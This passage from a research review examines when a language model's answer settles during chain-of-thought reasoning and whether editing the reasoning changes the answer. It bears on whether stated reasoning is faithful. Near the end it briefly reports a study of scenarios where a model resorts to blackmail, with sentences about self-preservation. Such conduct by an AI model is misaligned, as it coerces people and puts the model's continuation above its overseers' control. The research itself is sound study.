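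The boundary could also mark the point where the result first appears in the text. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes such a case in a mathematical trace. The answer's probability, estimated from the model's internal layers, rose to 1.00 only when the model wrote "Therefore, the minimum value is 16", although an earlier step contained the actual inference.

### Whether the later sentences had any effect

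Scalena and colleagues call the reasoning after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the answer without affecting it. Their main evidence is that the forced answer at the boundary already matches the final one, and that confidence then stays above τ. But the answer would also stay the same if the later reasoning checked it and found no error. Determining whether such a check had any influence would require knowing what the model would have answered if the check had found an error.

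They also changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on problems from AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition. They picked a fixed share of the numbers at random, shifted each by up to five, and forced the model to answer again. When they changed 20 per cent of the numbers before the boundary, the model gave its original answer in 61 per cent of runs, compared with 95 per cent when they changed the same share after it. When they changed 50 per cent, the figures were 27 and 72 per cent.

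This comparison is uneven. When Scalena and colleagues corrupted the numbers before the boundary, they also deleted everything after it, so the model had only damaged text. When they corrupted the later numbers, they left the earlier text intact, and that text was enough by itself to produce the answer. A better test would keep the whole trace in both conditions and damage only one part. If the model often reached the same answer despite a damaged beginning when the ending was intact, the ending would clearly have influence.

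The figure of 72 per cent is evidence against the claim, because corrupting the later text changed the answer in the other 28 per cent of runs. If the later text had no effect, this would almost never happen. The model may have copied a corrupted restatement of the result in those runs. That would still be an effect of the later text, but it would not show that the original sentences did anything useful.

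Later reasoning can also fix an answer, as it did after Zhou and colleagues inserted false corrections. Scalena and colleagues warn against concluding that the later text is useless. It might adjust the model's internal confidence or help with a follow-up question, and their method would not detect either effect.

The wording of a trace gives little sign of where the boundary is. Sentences that open with words such as "wait" or "but" were about as common after the boundary as before it. For Qwen3-14B, about 12 per cent of sentences began with "but" both before and after. So even when a model appears to be reconsidering, its forced answer may no longer be changing.

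### Two phases of entropy

Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, also report an abrupt change. They forced models to answer at regular intervals during reasoning traces on 100 problems in coding, mathematics, science and logic, and averaged the next-token entropy over each answer's tokens. They report that entropy is high while the model explores, then drops sharply and stays low. For one small Qwen model, accuracy was below 20 per cent before the drop and above 60 per cent after it.

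Their average curves may make the drop in entropy look sharper than it is, because they aligned the traces at their steepest fall before averaging. Random noise would also show a sharp fall if aligned this way, because each trace would be lined up where a high value happened to precede a low one. But noise would not produce the long stretch of low entropy that follows, so the difference between the entropy levels before and after the drop is better evidence than the drop's steepness.

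Individual traces were less tidy. Xu and colleagues scored each checkpoint by

Zᵢ = log [ f₁(Hᵢ) / f₀(Hᵢ) ]

where Hᵢ is the entropy at the checkpoint, and f₀ and f₁ are its typical distributions before and after the drop. A positive score means that the entropy looks more like the confident phase. In traces from a distilled DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, only 36 per cent stayed positive once they had become positive. Another 63 per cent became negative again at least once, and 1 per cent never became positive.

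This is a strict test of a clean switch. If a trace had 50 checkpoints after its drop, and each had a 2 per cent chance of a stray high reading, the trace would fail the test 64 per cent of the time. The paper's accuracy figures are also inconsistent. Those for the three groups imply about 62 per cent overall, but elsewhere the paper reports 41 per cent for the same model on the same benchmark. The 63 per cent is therefore weak evidence about how often models really return to uncertainty.

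Low entropy at the end of a trace does not mean the answer is right. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) cut traces at several points, told the model it had thought long enough, and sampled eight answers at each cut. In their results for DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 8B on competition problems, entropy fell along the trace in much the same way at every difficulty level and ended low whether the final answer was right or wrong.

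Eight samples give only a rough estimate, since an answer with a probability of 0.9 will appear in all eight 43 per cent of the time. The same error affects right and wrong answers, so the similarity between them is still hard to dismiss. Xu and colleagues also found that the distilled DeepSeek model's traces on AIME 2025 could enter the confident phase and end in a wrong answer. Those traces averaged about 19,200 tokens, compared with 7,500 for traces that reached the right answer. Wrong answers may therefore take longer to settle, but once they have settled, entropy does little to distinguish them from right ones.

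### Puzzles with several right answers

*Many Solutions, One Answer* gives the clearest evidence that commitment builds gradually. In its puzzles, five entities are matched one-to-one with five values, and a list of exclusions leaves several valid solutions. For each of three models, the researchers took one valid response to each of 24 puzzles with four or six solutions. They cut the reasoning at every tenth of its length and measured commitment at each cut as the share of 16 continuations that ended in the original solution.

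The median share first reached 90 per cent between 40 and 80 per cent of the way through the trace, depending on the model and the number of solutions. Each median comes from only 12 traces, so the exact positions are uncertain. But a model that had fixed its solution at the start would have given the same solution in nearly every continuation from the first cut.

Commitment also jumped partway through the build-up. At some point a model usually stops making deductions and tries a guess, for example by writing "Suppose E4 = V2". Between the last cut before this first guess and the first cut after it, commitment rose by 44 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B, 18 for OLMo-3.1-32B and 11 for gpt-oss-20b. Judging by how varied the models' repeated answers were, commitment began at roughly 40 to 50 per cent, so an even climb would add about five or six points per tenth of the trace. The jump is clear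 for Qwen and probably real for OLMo. For gpt-oss-20b, the interval of 1 to 22 points is compatible with an even climb.

A step at the first trial would make sense if the models searched in a fixed order and reported the first complete solution they found, because each trial would then rule out every solution that doesn't contain it, unless the model later backed up. On new puzzles, the researchers compared the models' answers with two such searches, one that starts with the entity that has the fewest options and one that goes through the entities by name. Where the two searches led to different solutions, 42 to 48 per cent of the answers matched the fewest-options search and 11 to 16 per cent matched the search by name. The account fits some models better than others. The first trial matched the prediction in 18 of 23 OLMo responses, but in only 10 of 24 from gpt-oss-20b.

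### Why both patterns appear

One reason is the difference, described earlier, between forced answers and continuations. A model might solve a problem in 95 per cent of its traces but only 5 per cent of the time when it answers directly. The probability of the right forced answer may then jump from 0.05 to 0.99 at the line that completes the calculation, because the model can now give the result without further reasoning. The probability estimated from continuations starts at 0.95 and hardly moves, because the model was already likely to reach that answer when the trace began.

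The puzzles, by contrast, have several valid solutions, so the question doesn't determine which one the model will report. Each choice during the search narrows the possibilities. Continuations would therefore probably converge slowly, even if a forced answer jumped at some point.

Averaging across traces can also make sudden jumps look like a gradual rise. Suppose that in four traces the probability of the final answer jumps from 0.10 to 0.99, at 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent of the length. The average rises steadily, from 0.10 at 10 per cent of the length to 0.32 at 30 per cent, 0.55 at 50 per cent, 0.77 at 70 per cent and 0.99 at 90 per cent, although no single trace rises this way. The slow rise of the medians in the puzzle study could partly come from jumps at different points in different traces, and cuts at every tenth of the length are too far apart to rule this out.

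The table collects the main results on where the answer settled. The measures differ, so only rows that share a measure are directly comparable.

| Measure | Model | Problems | Share of trace completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest rise in forced-answer confidence | gemma-4-26B | Mathematics, logic, science | 13–23% |
| Largest rise in forced-answer confidence | gpt-oss-20b | Mathematics, logic, science | 43–68% |
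| Drop in forced-answer entropy | Qwen3-14B | Easy / hard | 30% / 52% |
| Drop in forced-answer entropy | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Easy / hard | 31% / 54% |
| Drop in forced-answer entropy | DeepSeek-distilled 7B | Easy / hard | 34% / 56% |
| 90% of continuations agree (median) | Qwen3-1.7B | Puzzles with 4 / 6 solutions | 40% / 70% |
| 90% of continuations agree (median) | OLMo-3.1-32B | Puzzles with 4 / 6 solutions | 50% / 70% |
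| 90% of continuations agree (median) | gpt-oss-20b | Puzzles with 4 / 6 solutions | 80% / 80% |

Scalena and colleagues conclude that when the answer settles depends mainly on the model family, while Xu and colleagues conclude that it depends on question difficulty. Their samples may explain much of this disagreement. Xu and colleagues tested three models, all of them Qwen models or derived from one, so their study could reveal little about differences between families. Scalena and colleagues removed questions a model could answer directly, which are presumably the easy ones, so their data understate the effect of difficulty.

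Xu and colleagues also say that stronger models settle earlier, but their evidence for this is weak. Their models differ by at most four percentage points, and the one that settled first, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, was slightly less accurate on their benchmarks than the 4-billion-parameter one.

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues measured trajectories with continuations, and their results give some support to both sides. The standard deviation of commitment time was 16 per cent of the trace between models, about 7 per cent between tasks, and 17 per cent for particular combinations of model and task. It was largest, at 32 per cent, between traces from the same model on the same task, so a model's typical commitment time is a poor guide to any single trace.

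The same model can also settle on an answer differently depending on the task. Scalena and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b usually reached its final answer on MATH-500 without an intermediate guess, but often made two or three on the logic puzzles.

### Stopping early as a test

If the text after some point has no effect, a model that stops there should be right as often as one that finishes. Zhou and colleagues define π as the probability that an answer forced at that point is correct and Φ as the probability that the final answer will be correct, so the expected effect of the remaining text on accuracy is Φ − π. Suppose two traces each have a 50 per cent chance of ending correctly, but their forced answers are right 75 and 25 per cent of the time. Continuing lowers the first trace's chance of being correct by 25 points and raises the second's by 25. The average effect is zero, even though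 the remaining text has a large effect on each trace.

They estimated this difference for a distilled DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters, at 379 points where the forced answer was correct. Continuing the reasoning lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points. All four sampled continuations kept the correct answer at 348 of the points, and a few problems accounted for most of the losses.

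For unfinished traces as a whole, the remaining text was much more useful. Among traces still running between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, forced-answer accuracy rose by 20 points in the 7-billion-parameter version of the model. The hard part is to recognise which traces have finished, as some of the stopping rules that Zhou and colleagues tried on the smaller model show:

| Stopping rule | Accuracy | Average tokens |
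|---|---|---|
| Never stop early | 77.3% | 2,808 |
| Stop at the best point, knowing the right answer | 79.1% | 1,713 |
| Stop when forced answers agree | 65.5% | 1,625 |

With perfect knowledge of when to stop, one could remove 39 per cent of the tokens without losing accuracy. A rule that relied on agreement between forced answers used about as many tokens but lost almost 12 points of accuracy, so answers often changed after they appeared settled.

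Xu and colleagues found a similar problem with a rule that stops at the first confident forced answer. The rule lowered accuracy from 74.6 to 71.3 per cent on traces that switched cleanly to low entropy, and from 55.6 to 41.0 per cent on traces that went back and forth. So at least some of the returns to high entropy were probably real changes, not measurement noise.

Xu and colleagues' own rule adds up the scores Zᵢ and stops the trace only after sustained evidence. Averaged over three models and three benchmarks, it shortened the traces by 11.1 per cent and lowered accuracy from 64.3 to 63.1 per cent. One would expect a much larger saving if reasoning were finished at the drop in entropy, which came between 30 and 56 per cent of the way through. They chose a cautious threshold because accuracy kept improving for about 20 steps after the drop, so the text just after an apparent commitment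 evidently still helped.

Scalena and colleagues trained a probe to detect final guesses from gpt-oss-20b's activations and stopped the model when the probe fired. On MATH-500, stopping at the first signal saved 39 per cent of the tokens and kept 89 per cent of the full accuracy. Waiting for five signals in a row saved 26 per cent and kept 98 per cent. On the logic puzzles, the probe saved only 6 per cent of the tokens, yet accuracy fell from 97 to 86 per cent. Some of these losses must come from the probe firing before the boundary, so they don't prove that the text after the boundary mattered.

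## What happens to the answer when the explanation is changed

Stopping a trace early only removes its ending. Researchers can also change what the text says and see whether the answer changes with it. If a is the answer the model gave after the original explanation z, and z′ is the edited version, the influence of the edit on that answer is

p(a | x, z) − p(a | x, z′)

The question x stays the same, so any difference in the answer must come from the change to the explanation. But most edits change several things at once. A planted mistake can alter a step of the working, the conclusion stated after it, and how closely the text resembles the model's own writing. Much of the disagreement in this literature is about which of these changed the answer.

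### Four early tests

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues set out tests that many later experiments build on. They gave a 175-billion-parameter assistant model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and sampled 100 explanations per question, averaging about four sentences each. Then they edited the explanations in four ways.

| Edit | Possibility under test | Result in 2023 |
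|---|---|---|
| Cut the explanation short | The answer was fixed before the explanation | Varied greatly between tasks |
| Insert a mistake and let the model continue | The answer was fixed before the explanation | Varied greatly between tasks |
| Replace the text with dots | Extra computation helps, whatever the text says | No gain in accuracy |
| Reword the beginning and let the model continue | The exact wording carries hidden information | Accuracy almost unchanged |

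Lanham and colleagues summarised the truncation test by plotting how often the model's answer matched the one it gave after the full explanation, then measuring the area above the curve. This area is roughly the share of mismatches, averaged over the length of the explanation. It was 0.44 for AQuA, the algebra problems described earlier, and 0.02 for easy school science questions. With inserted mistakes, the values were 0.52 and 0.07.

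In one of the algebra problems, 30 per cent of a fictional people own a television and 24 per cent of those owners have at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2 per cent. The researchers changed 24 to 20 in the explanation, and the model carried the error forward to 6 per cent, which was not an option. It then chose 4.67 per cent, although the correct answer was slightly closer to 6, so the explanation clearly influenced its choice.

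Explanations that influenced the answer more did not always improve accuracy more. Truncating the explanation changed the answer more often on LogiQA, a set of logic questions, than on any other task except AQuA, yet explanations raised accuracy on LogiQA by only one percentage point. Evidently, an explanation can make a right answer wrong about as often as it makes a wrong answer right.

Lanham and colleagues compared how often models of different sizes gave the same answer with and without an explanation. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one, which they took as a sign that larger models reason less faithfully. But a model biased towards the letter A will often give the same answer twice because of that bias alone. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) therefore divides the same-answer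 rate by how often the model repeats a letter when the options are reordered. A same-answer rate of 80 per cent becomes 1 if the model repeats its letter 80 per cent of the time, and 3.2 if it does so 25 per cent of the time.

Even a corrected score measures the explanation's influence on the answer, not its faithfulness. A capable model may not need the explanation to answer an easy question, but the explanation could still accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

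The earlier finding that filler text does not help no longer holds for recent models. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) had already cautioned that larger models might benefit from filler even though Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did not. Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens* tested Anthropic's Opus 4.5 on fairly easy competition mathematics without letting it reason. Filler such as a row of counting numbers raised its accuracy from 45 to 51 per cent, and repeating the problem had a similar effect. So the model can use the extra tokens for computation that the text does not describe.

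Rewording can also reduce accuracy. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that reasoning models often recover from an inserted error after expressing doubt. Paraphrasing the traces tended to remove these expressions, and the models then became less accurate. The wording mattered in this case, but not because it contained a hidden code. The four-sentence explanations of 2023 probably contained little self-correction that paraphrasing could remove.

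### Transplanted reasoning and a single suggestion

Okcu and colleagues edited reasoning that led to an action. In their 9×9 maze, gpt-oss-20b had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. At each turn it saw the whole map and whether it held the key, but none of its earlier moves or reasoning. Before editing, the researchers tracked how the model's preference for a move developed by forcing it to choose one at up to 80 points in each of 1,276 reasoning traces.

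The probability of the move the model eventually made averaged 0.35 over the first tenth of the trace and 0.92 over the last quarter. The median trace settled on its leading move 49 per cent of the way through, or 65 per cent if the move must also keep a probability above 0.8. Longer traces settled later, at 60 per cent for the longest quarter of traces and 32 per cent for the shortest.

The prompt alone made some moves more likely than others. Before any reasoning, the move the model eventually chose had an average probability of 0.34, compared with 0.25 by chance. When the model eventually moved right, the probability of that move started at 0.66.

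Okcu and colleagues checked whether the model was just repeating a move it had already named. They kept only the points before the trace first mentioned a move as a candidate, and the average still rose from 0.35 to 0.92. This is reasonable evidence against simple repetition, but it has two weaknesses. The averages for late points can only come from traces that named a move late, and a trace can indicate a move without naming it, for example by giving the coordinates of the next cell.

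To test whether the text itself produced the preference, the researchers took the prompt from one decision and added the first 10, 50 or 90 per cent of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move. Across 396 such pairs, the move that the added reasoning had originally led to had an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on how much was added, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the prompt's original move. Explicitly telling the model to disregard the mismatched reasoning changed the forced move in only 5.8 per cent of cases.

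The prompt still had some effect. At the 90 per cent cut, the forced move matched the reasoning in 98.5 per cent of control pairs, where prompt and reasoning agreed, and in 68.9 per cent of mismatched pairs.

The result at the 10 per cent cut is puzzling. The model gave a trace's eventual move a probability of only about 0.35 when the opening followed its original prompt, but about 0.60 when the opening was transplanted to a prompt that favoured a different move. If many of the transplanted traces ended in a move to the right, the model's initial bias towards that move could explain part of the effect. Results broken down by direction would help to settle this. The later cuts are better evidence because by then the model normally favours the trace's eventual move strongly under the original prompt.

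A much smaller edit was often enough to change the answer. Okcu and colleagues inserted one sentence at each of 240 points in the traces, then forced the model to choose a move. The sentence was written as if the model had rechecked the map and found its second-choice move correct. The table covers the 201 cases in which the suggested move differed from the one the model had eventually made.

| Probability of the eventual move before the suggestion | Forced moves that switched to the suggestion |
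|---|---|
| Below 0.7 | 100% |
| 0.7 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or more | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence of similar form that named no move changed the leading move in 9.6 per cent of cases. A sentence endorsing the current favourite raised that move's average probability from 0.757 to 0.989. The effect therefore came mostly from the named move rather than the interruption. The top group had about 40 cases, so the 62.5 per cent figure has a standard error of about eight points, but it is still far above the neutral rate.

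High confidence made switching somewhat less likely, but the effect is smaller than it appears in the table. Confident points tend to come late in a trace, and when Okcu and colleagues controlled for position, the correlation between confidence and switching weakened from −0.42 to −0.18.

The model had to move immediately after the suggestion, so it had no chance to check it. The answers that Zhou and colleagues planted had little effect once their model could continue, so the maze model might also have rejected the suggestion if it had kept reasoning. The maze result doesn't show how often it would have done so. Editing the model's activations redirected the move much less often than editing the text.

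### A surer choice without a surer picture of the maze

Okcu and colleagues tested whether the model becomes surer of its move because it becomes surer of its situation, using 3,194 decisions. They trained probes on activations from just before the reasoning and from its end to predict the model's position, whether it held the key and whether the door was open. They then combined these predictions into a distribution over all 142 possible situations.

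The entropy of this distribution rose from 1.49 to 2.09. If these figures use natural logarithms, that is equivalent to an increase from about 4.5 to 8 equally likely situations. In situations outside the probes' training data, their top prediction of the position was exactly right 35 per cent of the time before reasoning and 13 per cent afterwards. So the choice of move narrowed while the maze situation decoded by the probes became less certain.

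This need not mean that the model lost information about its position. The earlier activations come from the end of the prompt, just after the map, and the later ones from the last three tokens of reasoning, which may mostly carry information about the next move. The model can still use the map earlier in its context. When the researchers asked it about nearby walls, the key and the door, the entropy of its replies fell slightly around commitment, from 0.39 to 0.34 bits.

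But the accuracy of those replies rose only from 82.8 to 83.0 per cent. The leading move changed 682 times, and only 14 of those changes coincided with a change in whether any of six replies was correct. In three other cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and chose that direction anyway. So there is little sign that the model settled on a move because it had corrected a mistake about the maze, at least in the 46 decisions for which the researchers collected such reports.

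Reasoning may instead bring the move into line with information the model already has. Okcu and colleagues inferred from the model's moves how much it valued each situation, then calculated how far each move fell short of the best available one, given the decoded uncertainty. The average shortfall dropped from 0.47 before reasoning to 0.27 after. This evidence is suggestive but weak, because they fitted separate value estimates before and after reasoning, and these predicted only 29 and 45 per cent of the model's moves in new situations, respectively.

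### The line that states the answer

The suggestion in the maze worked by naming a move. Step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems usually also end by naming the answer, as in "The answer is 24". *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) shows that this last line can badly distort experiments that corrupt the reasoning.

Garcia gave small open models school mathematics problems with correct solutions, but corrupted the first, middle or last third of each solution by swapping operations and adding one to numbers. With Qwen 2.5-3B, corrupting the last third cut accuracy from 97 to 21 per cent, while corrupting either of the other parts did not reduce it. This appears to show that the last steps contain the calculation that matters.

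Garcia then replaced only the answer line with a placeholder sentence and kept all the working. Corrupting the last third now lowered accuracy from 96 to 92 per cent, a loss of 4 points compared with 76 before. Some of this reduction may be because the last third contained less to corrupt without the answer. But if the late working had been essential, corrupting it should still have lowered accuracy by more than 4 points.

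A second experiment varied the working and the answer line independently. The table shows how often the models gave the correct answer.

| Working | Answer line | Qwen 2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong | Correct | 95% | 99% |
| Correct | Wrong | 40% | 35% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 5% |

The answer line mattered more than the working in both models. Garcia describes the effect of the working as only a few points, but that was true only when the answer line was correct. When the line was wrong, correct working raised accuracy by 38 points in the smaller model and 31 in the larger one.

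Larger Qwen 2.5 models were less likely to follow a wrong line after correct working. On the same set of problems, the model with 7 billion parameters followed it 59 per cent of the time, the one with 14 billion 6 per cent and the one with 32 billion 1 per cent. The trend is less consistent across model families, since Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, followed the wrong line 30 per cent of the time and Qwen3-14B 48 per cent. Garcia tested only one model of 32 billion parameters and none of the much larger commercial ones.

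Garcia also reports that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model followed the wrong line every time, but that result comes from a different version of the test, with a more forceful final statement. It also includes replies that matched the wrong number except for a minus sign. Counting only exact matches lowers the rate to 30 per cent. The model's accuracy was zero under either count, so the wrong line certainly hurt its performance, but the comparison on a common set of problems is a better guide to the effect of model size.

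Position mattered as well as content. When Garcia moved the wrong answer to a header before the question, the 7-billion-parameter model followed it only 2 per cent of the time. A base version of the model, without instruction tuning, followed a wrong last line 90 per cent of the time, so training to obey users is unlikely to be the main cause of this behaviour. The model may be continuing a familiar pattern in which the reply repeats the answer stated just before it.

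### Reading an explanation and writing one

In these experiments the models read a finished solution, whereas a model writing its own has no answer line yet. Garcia had Qwen 2.5-3B write solutions to 200 problems and forced an answer after each step. The model was right 1.5 per cent of the time before writing any steps, 2 per cent after one step, 14 per cent after two, 27 per cent after three and 56 per cent after the whole solution. The steps evidently supplied results that it could not produce immediately.

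Garcia concludes that the answer is not determined early while the model is writing. The evidence doesn't establish this, because forced answers could be inaccurate even if nearly all continuations would reach the same answer. The experiment still shows that a model can depend on its working while it writes and rely mainly on the stated conclusion afterwards.

This reliance is not necessarily a fault. In an unedited trace, the working normally determines the answer line, which then determines the final answer. If someone corrupts the working but leaves the line intact, the corruption can't change the line, so the working appears to have little influence even though it originally produced the answer in that line. The source of the text seems to matter less. When Garcia put a wrong answer line after solutions that the 3-billion-parameter model had written itself, the model gave that answer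 69 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for solutions from the dataset.

The distinction also limits what Garcia's results imply about the 2023 tests. Garcia presents one experiment as a re-run of Lanham and colleagues' protocol, and finds that the last steps no longer seem important once the answer line is removed. But Lanham and colleagues let the model write the rest of the explanation after the planted mistake, so the error could spread to the conclusion, as it did in the television problem. They also avoided paraphrasing whole explanations, because the last steps almost always stated the answer. The answer line is a serious problem mainly for experiments that corrupt a finished text instead of letting the model continue from the mistake.

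### Swapping traces on questions that divide people

Some questions have no single right answer, so it matters how a model spreads its probability over the options. In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) used about 4,600 such questions, each answered by 100 people. In two of the three datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the task is to decide whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, αNLI, the task is to pick the more likely of two explanations for an event.

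Seven open reasoning models wrote traces for these questions. Each model then answered after reading each of the seven models' traces separately, giving 49 combinations of reader and writer. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy depended almost entirely on which model had written the trace. On MNLI, every reader of one Qwen model's traces scored 64.4 per cent, and every reader of gpt-oss-20b's traces scored 67.2 per cent.

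They also compared the readers' probabilities with the human answers, using Jensen–Shannon distance and Spearman's correlation. Jensen–Shannon distance measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they are the same. Spearman's correlation compares only the order of the options, so it is 1 when the model ranks them as people do.

To separate the effects of reader and writer, they split the variation in each grid into parts:

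total sum of squares = reader part + trace part + remainder

Each sum of squares adds up squared differences from an average. Suppose one reader scores 0.60 and 0.70 with two sets of traces, and another scores 0.62 and 0.72. The overall average is 0.66. Each reader's average differs from it by 0.01, and the average for each set of traces differs by 0.05. Over the four scores, the readers contribute 4 × 0.01² = 0.0004 and the traces 4 × 0.05² = 0.01, which are 4 and 96 per cent of the variation. The table shows the actual shares for complete traces.

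| Measure | Questions | Trace | Reader | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | MNLI | 99.5% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Accuracy | SNLI | 98.6% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Distance from human distribution | MNLI | 8.7% | 83.3% | 8.1% |
| Distance from human distribution | SNLI | 22.2% | 67.7% | 10.1% |
| Agreement with human ranking | MNLI | 13.1% | 71.1% | 15.7% |
| Agreement with human ranking | SNLI | 3.3% | 81.7% | 15.0% |

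On αNLI, the trace explains 99.4 per cent of the variation in accuracy and the same share of the variation in ranking, because there are only two options and the top answer fixes their order. On other datasets, the trace seems to determine which option the reader ranks first, while the reader's own tendencies largely determine how well it orders and weights the others.

These percentages are shares of the differences within each grid, so a share of 99.5 per cent does not mean that the trace produces 99.5 per cent of the accuracy. The differences are small, with accuracy on MNLI ranging only from about 61 to 69 per cent and distance from the human distribution from 0.070 to 0.086. All seven writers might also be giving readers much the same useful information, which the percentages would not measure because it does not vary between traces.

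The results on distance have a further problem. A model gives each token a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. Chen and colleagues skipped the exponentiation and divided the raw scores by their sum. For scores of 20, 15 and 10, their method gives 0.44, 0.33 and 0.22, whereas softmax gives about 0.993, 0.007 and 0.00005. They therefore studied a much flatter distribution than the model's own.

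As a check, the study also used softmax on MNLI and got similar shares, 77 per cent for the reader and 13 per cent for the trace. But it used a temperature of 10, which divides the scores by 10 before softmax is applied and gives 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 in the same example, which is almost as flat. The ranking result is more reliable because neither method changes the order of the options. The study shows that a trace has a limited effect on which option comes second, but not that a model stays appropriately uncertain after reading it.

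Most of the trace's effect on the top answer comes near the end. On MNLI, the first eight tenths of the trace explained 38 per cent of the variation in accuracy, the first nine tenths explained 65 per cent and the full trace explained 99.5 per cent. On SNLI, adding the last tenth raised the share from 44 to 99 per cent. Chen and colleagues' examples end with explicit conclusions such as "Thus choose A", which they did not remove, so the readers may largely have been following a stated answer, as Garcia's models did. Repeating the swap without these conclusions would show how much the rest of the reasoning contributes.

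### When inserted text makes a model less certain

Inserted text can also widen the distribution of a model's answers. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) gave a model open-ended prompts, such as one asking it to think of a food and explain why it is interesting. Over 50 samples per prompt, the instruction-tuned model kept returning to a few topics, while its base version varied much more. The tuned model had apparently settled on a likely topic before it wrote its first word.

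The researchers then started the model's reply with words such as "Haggis is" and let it continue. For comparison, they used the same opening after a prompt that had asked about haggis. In all eight topics they tried, the tuned model's next-token entropy over the continuation was higher when the opening followed the open-ended prompt. In the base model, it was lower. (One sentence in the paper gives the opposite direction for the tuned model, but the figure caption and abstract both match the direction reported here.)

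Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that the base model was not about to write about any particular topic, so the opening narrowed its options, whereas the tuned model was about to write about something else. The vaguer prompt could lead to higher entropy even without such a conflict, but this alone would not explain why the base model showed the reverse.

They also studied what a single unexpected token does. The surprise of a token, S, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a token with a probability of 0.01 has a surprise of 4.6 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If H is the entropy before the token and ΔH the change after it, their results roughly fit

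ΔH / H ≈ a (S − H) / H + β

H is also the average surprise of a token the model samples itself, so S − H is how much more surprising this token was than expected. The coefficient a was positive, so unusually surprising tokens tended to raise the entropy of what came next. The constant β was strongly negative at the start of a chat reply and near zero for web text. When the researchers shifted the model's activations towards those typical of surprising input, its entropy also rose, so surprise is probably part of the cause.

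Five large models each had lower entropy on their own replies than on the other four models' replies to the same prompts. So in any experiment that gives a model a reasoning trace it didn't write, the trace's style could make the model less certain, whatever the trace argues. When Asvin G. and Lindsey asked a model whether someone else had begun its reply, the model also often detected the inserted text.

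All of this concerns next-token entropy, not the entropy of an answer. The maze gives a more direct but ambiguous hint about answer entropy. At the 90 per cent cut, the move that matched the reasoning had an average probability of 0.97 when the prompt agreed with it and 0.67 when it did not. The model may have been less certain in each mismatched case, or it may have been nearly certain every time but favoured the prompt's move or some other move in about a third of them. The entropy of each choice would distinguish these possibilities.

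### Controls for a sound experiment

Garcia recommends first checking how well the model does with the question alone. Qwen 2.5-3B solved 6 per cent of the school problems that way and 97 per cent when given a correct solution, so the text could make a large difference to its answers. If the two figures had been close, an unchanged answer after an edit would have been weak evidence about the text's influence, because the model could have answered without it. Garcia also advises recording where the answer appears in the text, and editing the beginning, middle and end separately.

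An edit also needs a comparison edit of similar length and style that leaves the relevant content unchanged, like the neutral sentence in the maze. Even neutral text can have effects. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, adding neutral text made traces more than three times as long. One of Garcia's placeholders, a sentence introducing a check of the calculation, led Phi-3-mini to put a minus sign in front of 58 of 100 answers. Using several neutral versions and checking whether they give similar results is safer.

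A step may have influenced the answer even if changing that step leaves the answer the same. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) changed one step at a time and left the rest of the trace intact. Deleting a step, paraphrasing it or replacing it with filler led to very similar outcomes, since the model could usually recover the answer from other steps. If a trace calculates 12 in one line and repeats it in the next, removing either line may leave the answer unchanged even though removing both changes it. Experiments should therefore also remove related steps together.

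If a model can keep writing after a step is deleted, it may write that step again. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, recommend sampling many continuations from the model and selecting those with the desired property, instead of editing the explanation by hand. They found that hand-made edits had small and unstable effects compared with resampling in decision-making tasks. They also used resampling on scenarios in which a model resorts to blackmail, and found that its sentences about self-preservation had little causal effect on that choice. The selected continuations may differ in more than the chosen property, but the model would plausibly have written them.

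After each edit to the explanation, researchers should collect both a forced answer and several free continuations, because a planted conclusion may change only the forced answer.

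## Answers chosen before the explanation is written

Editing a reasoning trace shows whether its text can change the answer, but not whether the model already favoured that answer before it started writing. To test for an early preference, researchers force an answer before any reasoning, try to predict the final answer from the model's activations, or push those activations towards a different answer. On easy questions, these methods often find the final answer at the start, though the reasoning might still be able to change it.

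### The same answer from start to finish

In *Chain-of-Probe*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) gave multiple-choice questions to open models such as Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. They made each model answer before it began reasoning and again after every sentence of its reasoning. They call it early answering when the same option leads every time. Several models did this on nearly half of the MMLU questions, so Wang and colleagues suggest that half of the explanations might be unnecessary.

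That conclusion seems premature, because an option that leads throughout counts as an early answer even if it starts at only 0.30, when the model is nearly undecided.

Early answers were also right more often than answers that changed during reasoning, generally by more than 20 percentage points. Wang and colleagues attribute this gap to the difficulty of the questions, not to harm done by changing answers. Suppose a model gets 45 of 50 easy questions right and never changes those answers. On 50 hard questions it changes every answer, and the number correct rises from 10 to 25. Its changed answers are right only 50 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for the unchanged ones, even though the changes gave it 15 more correct answers. In the real data, too, changes from wrong to right outnumbered changes from right to wrong.

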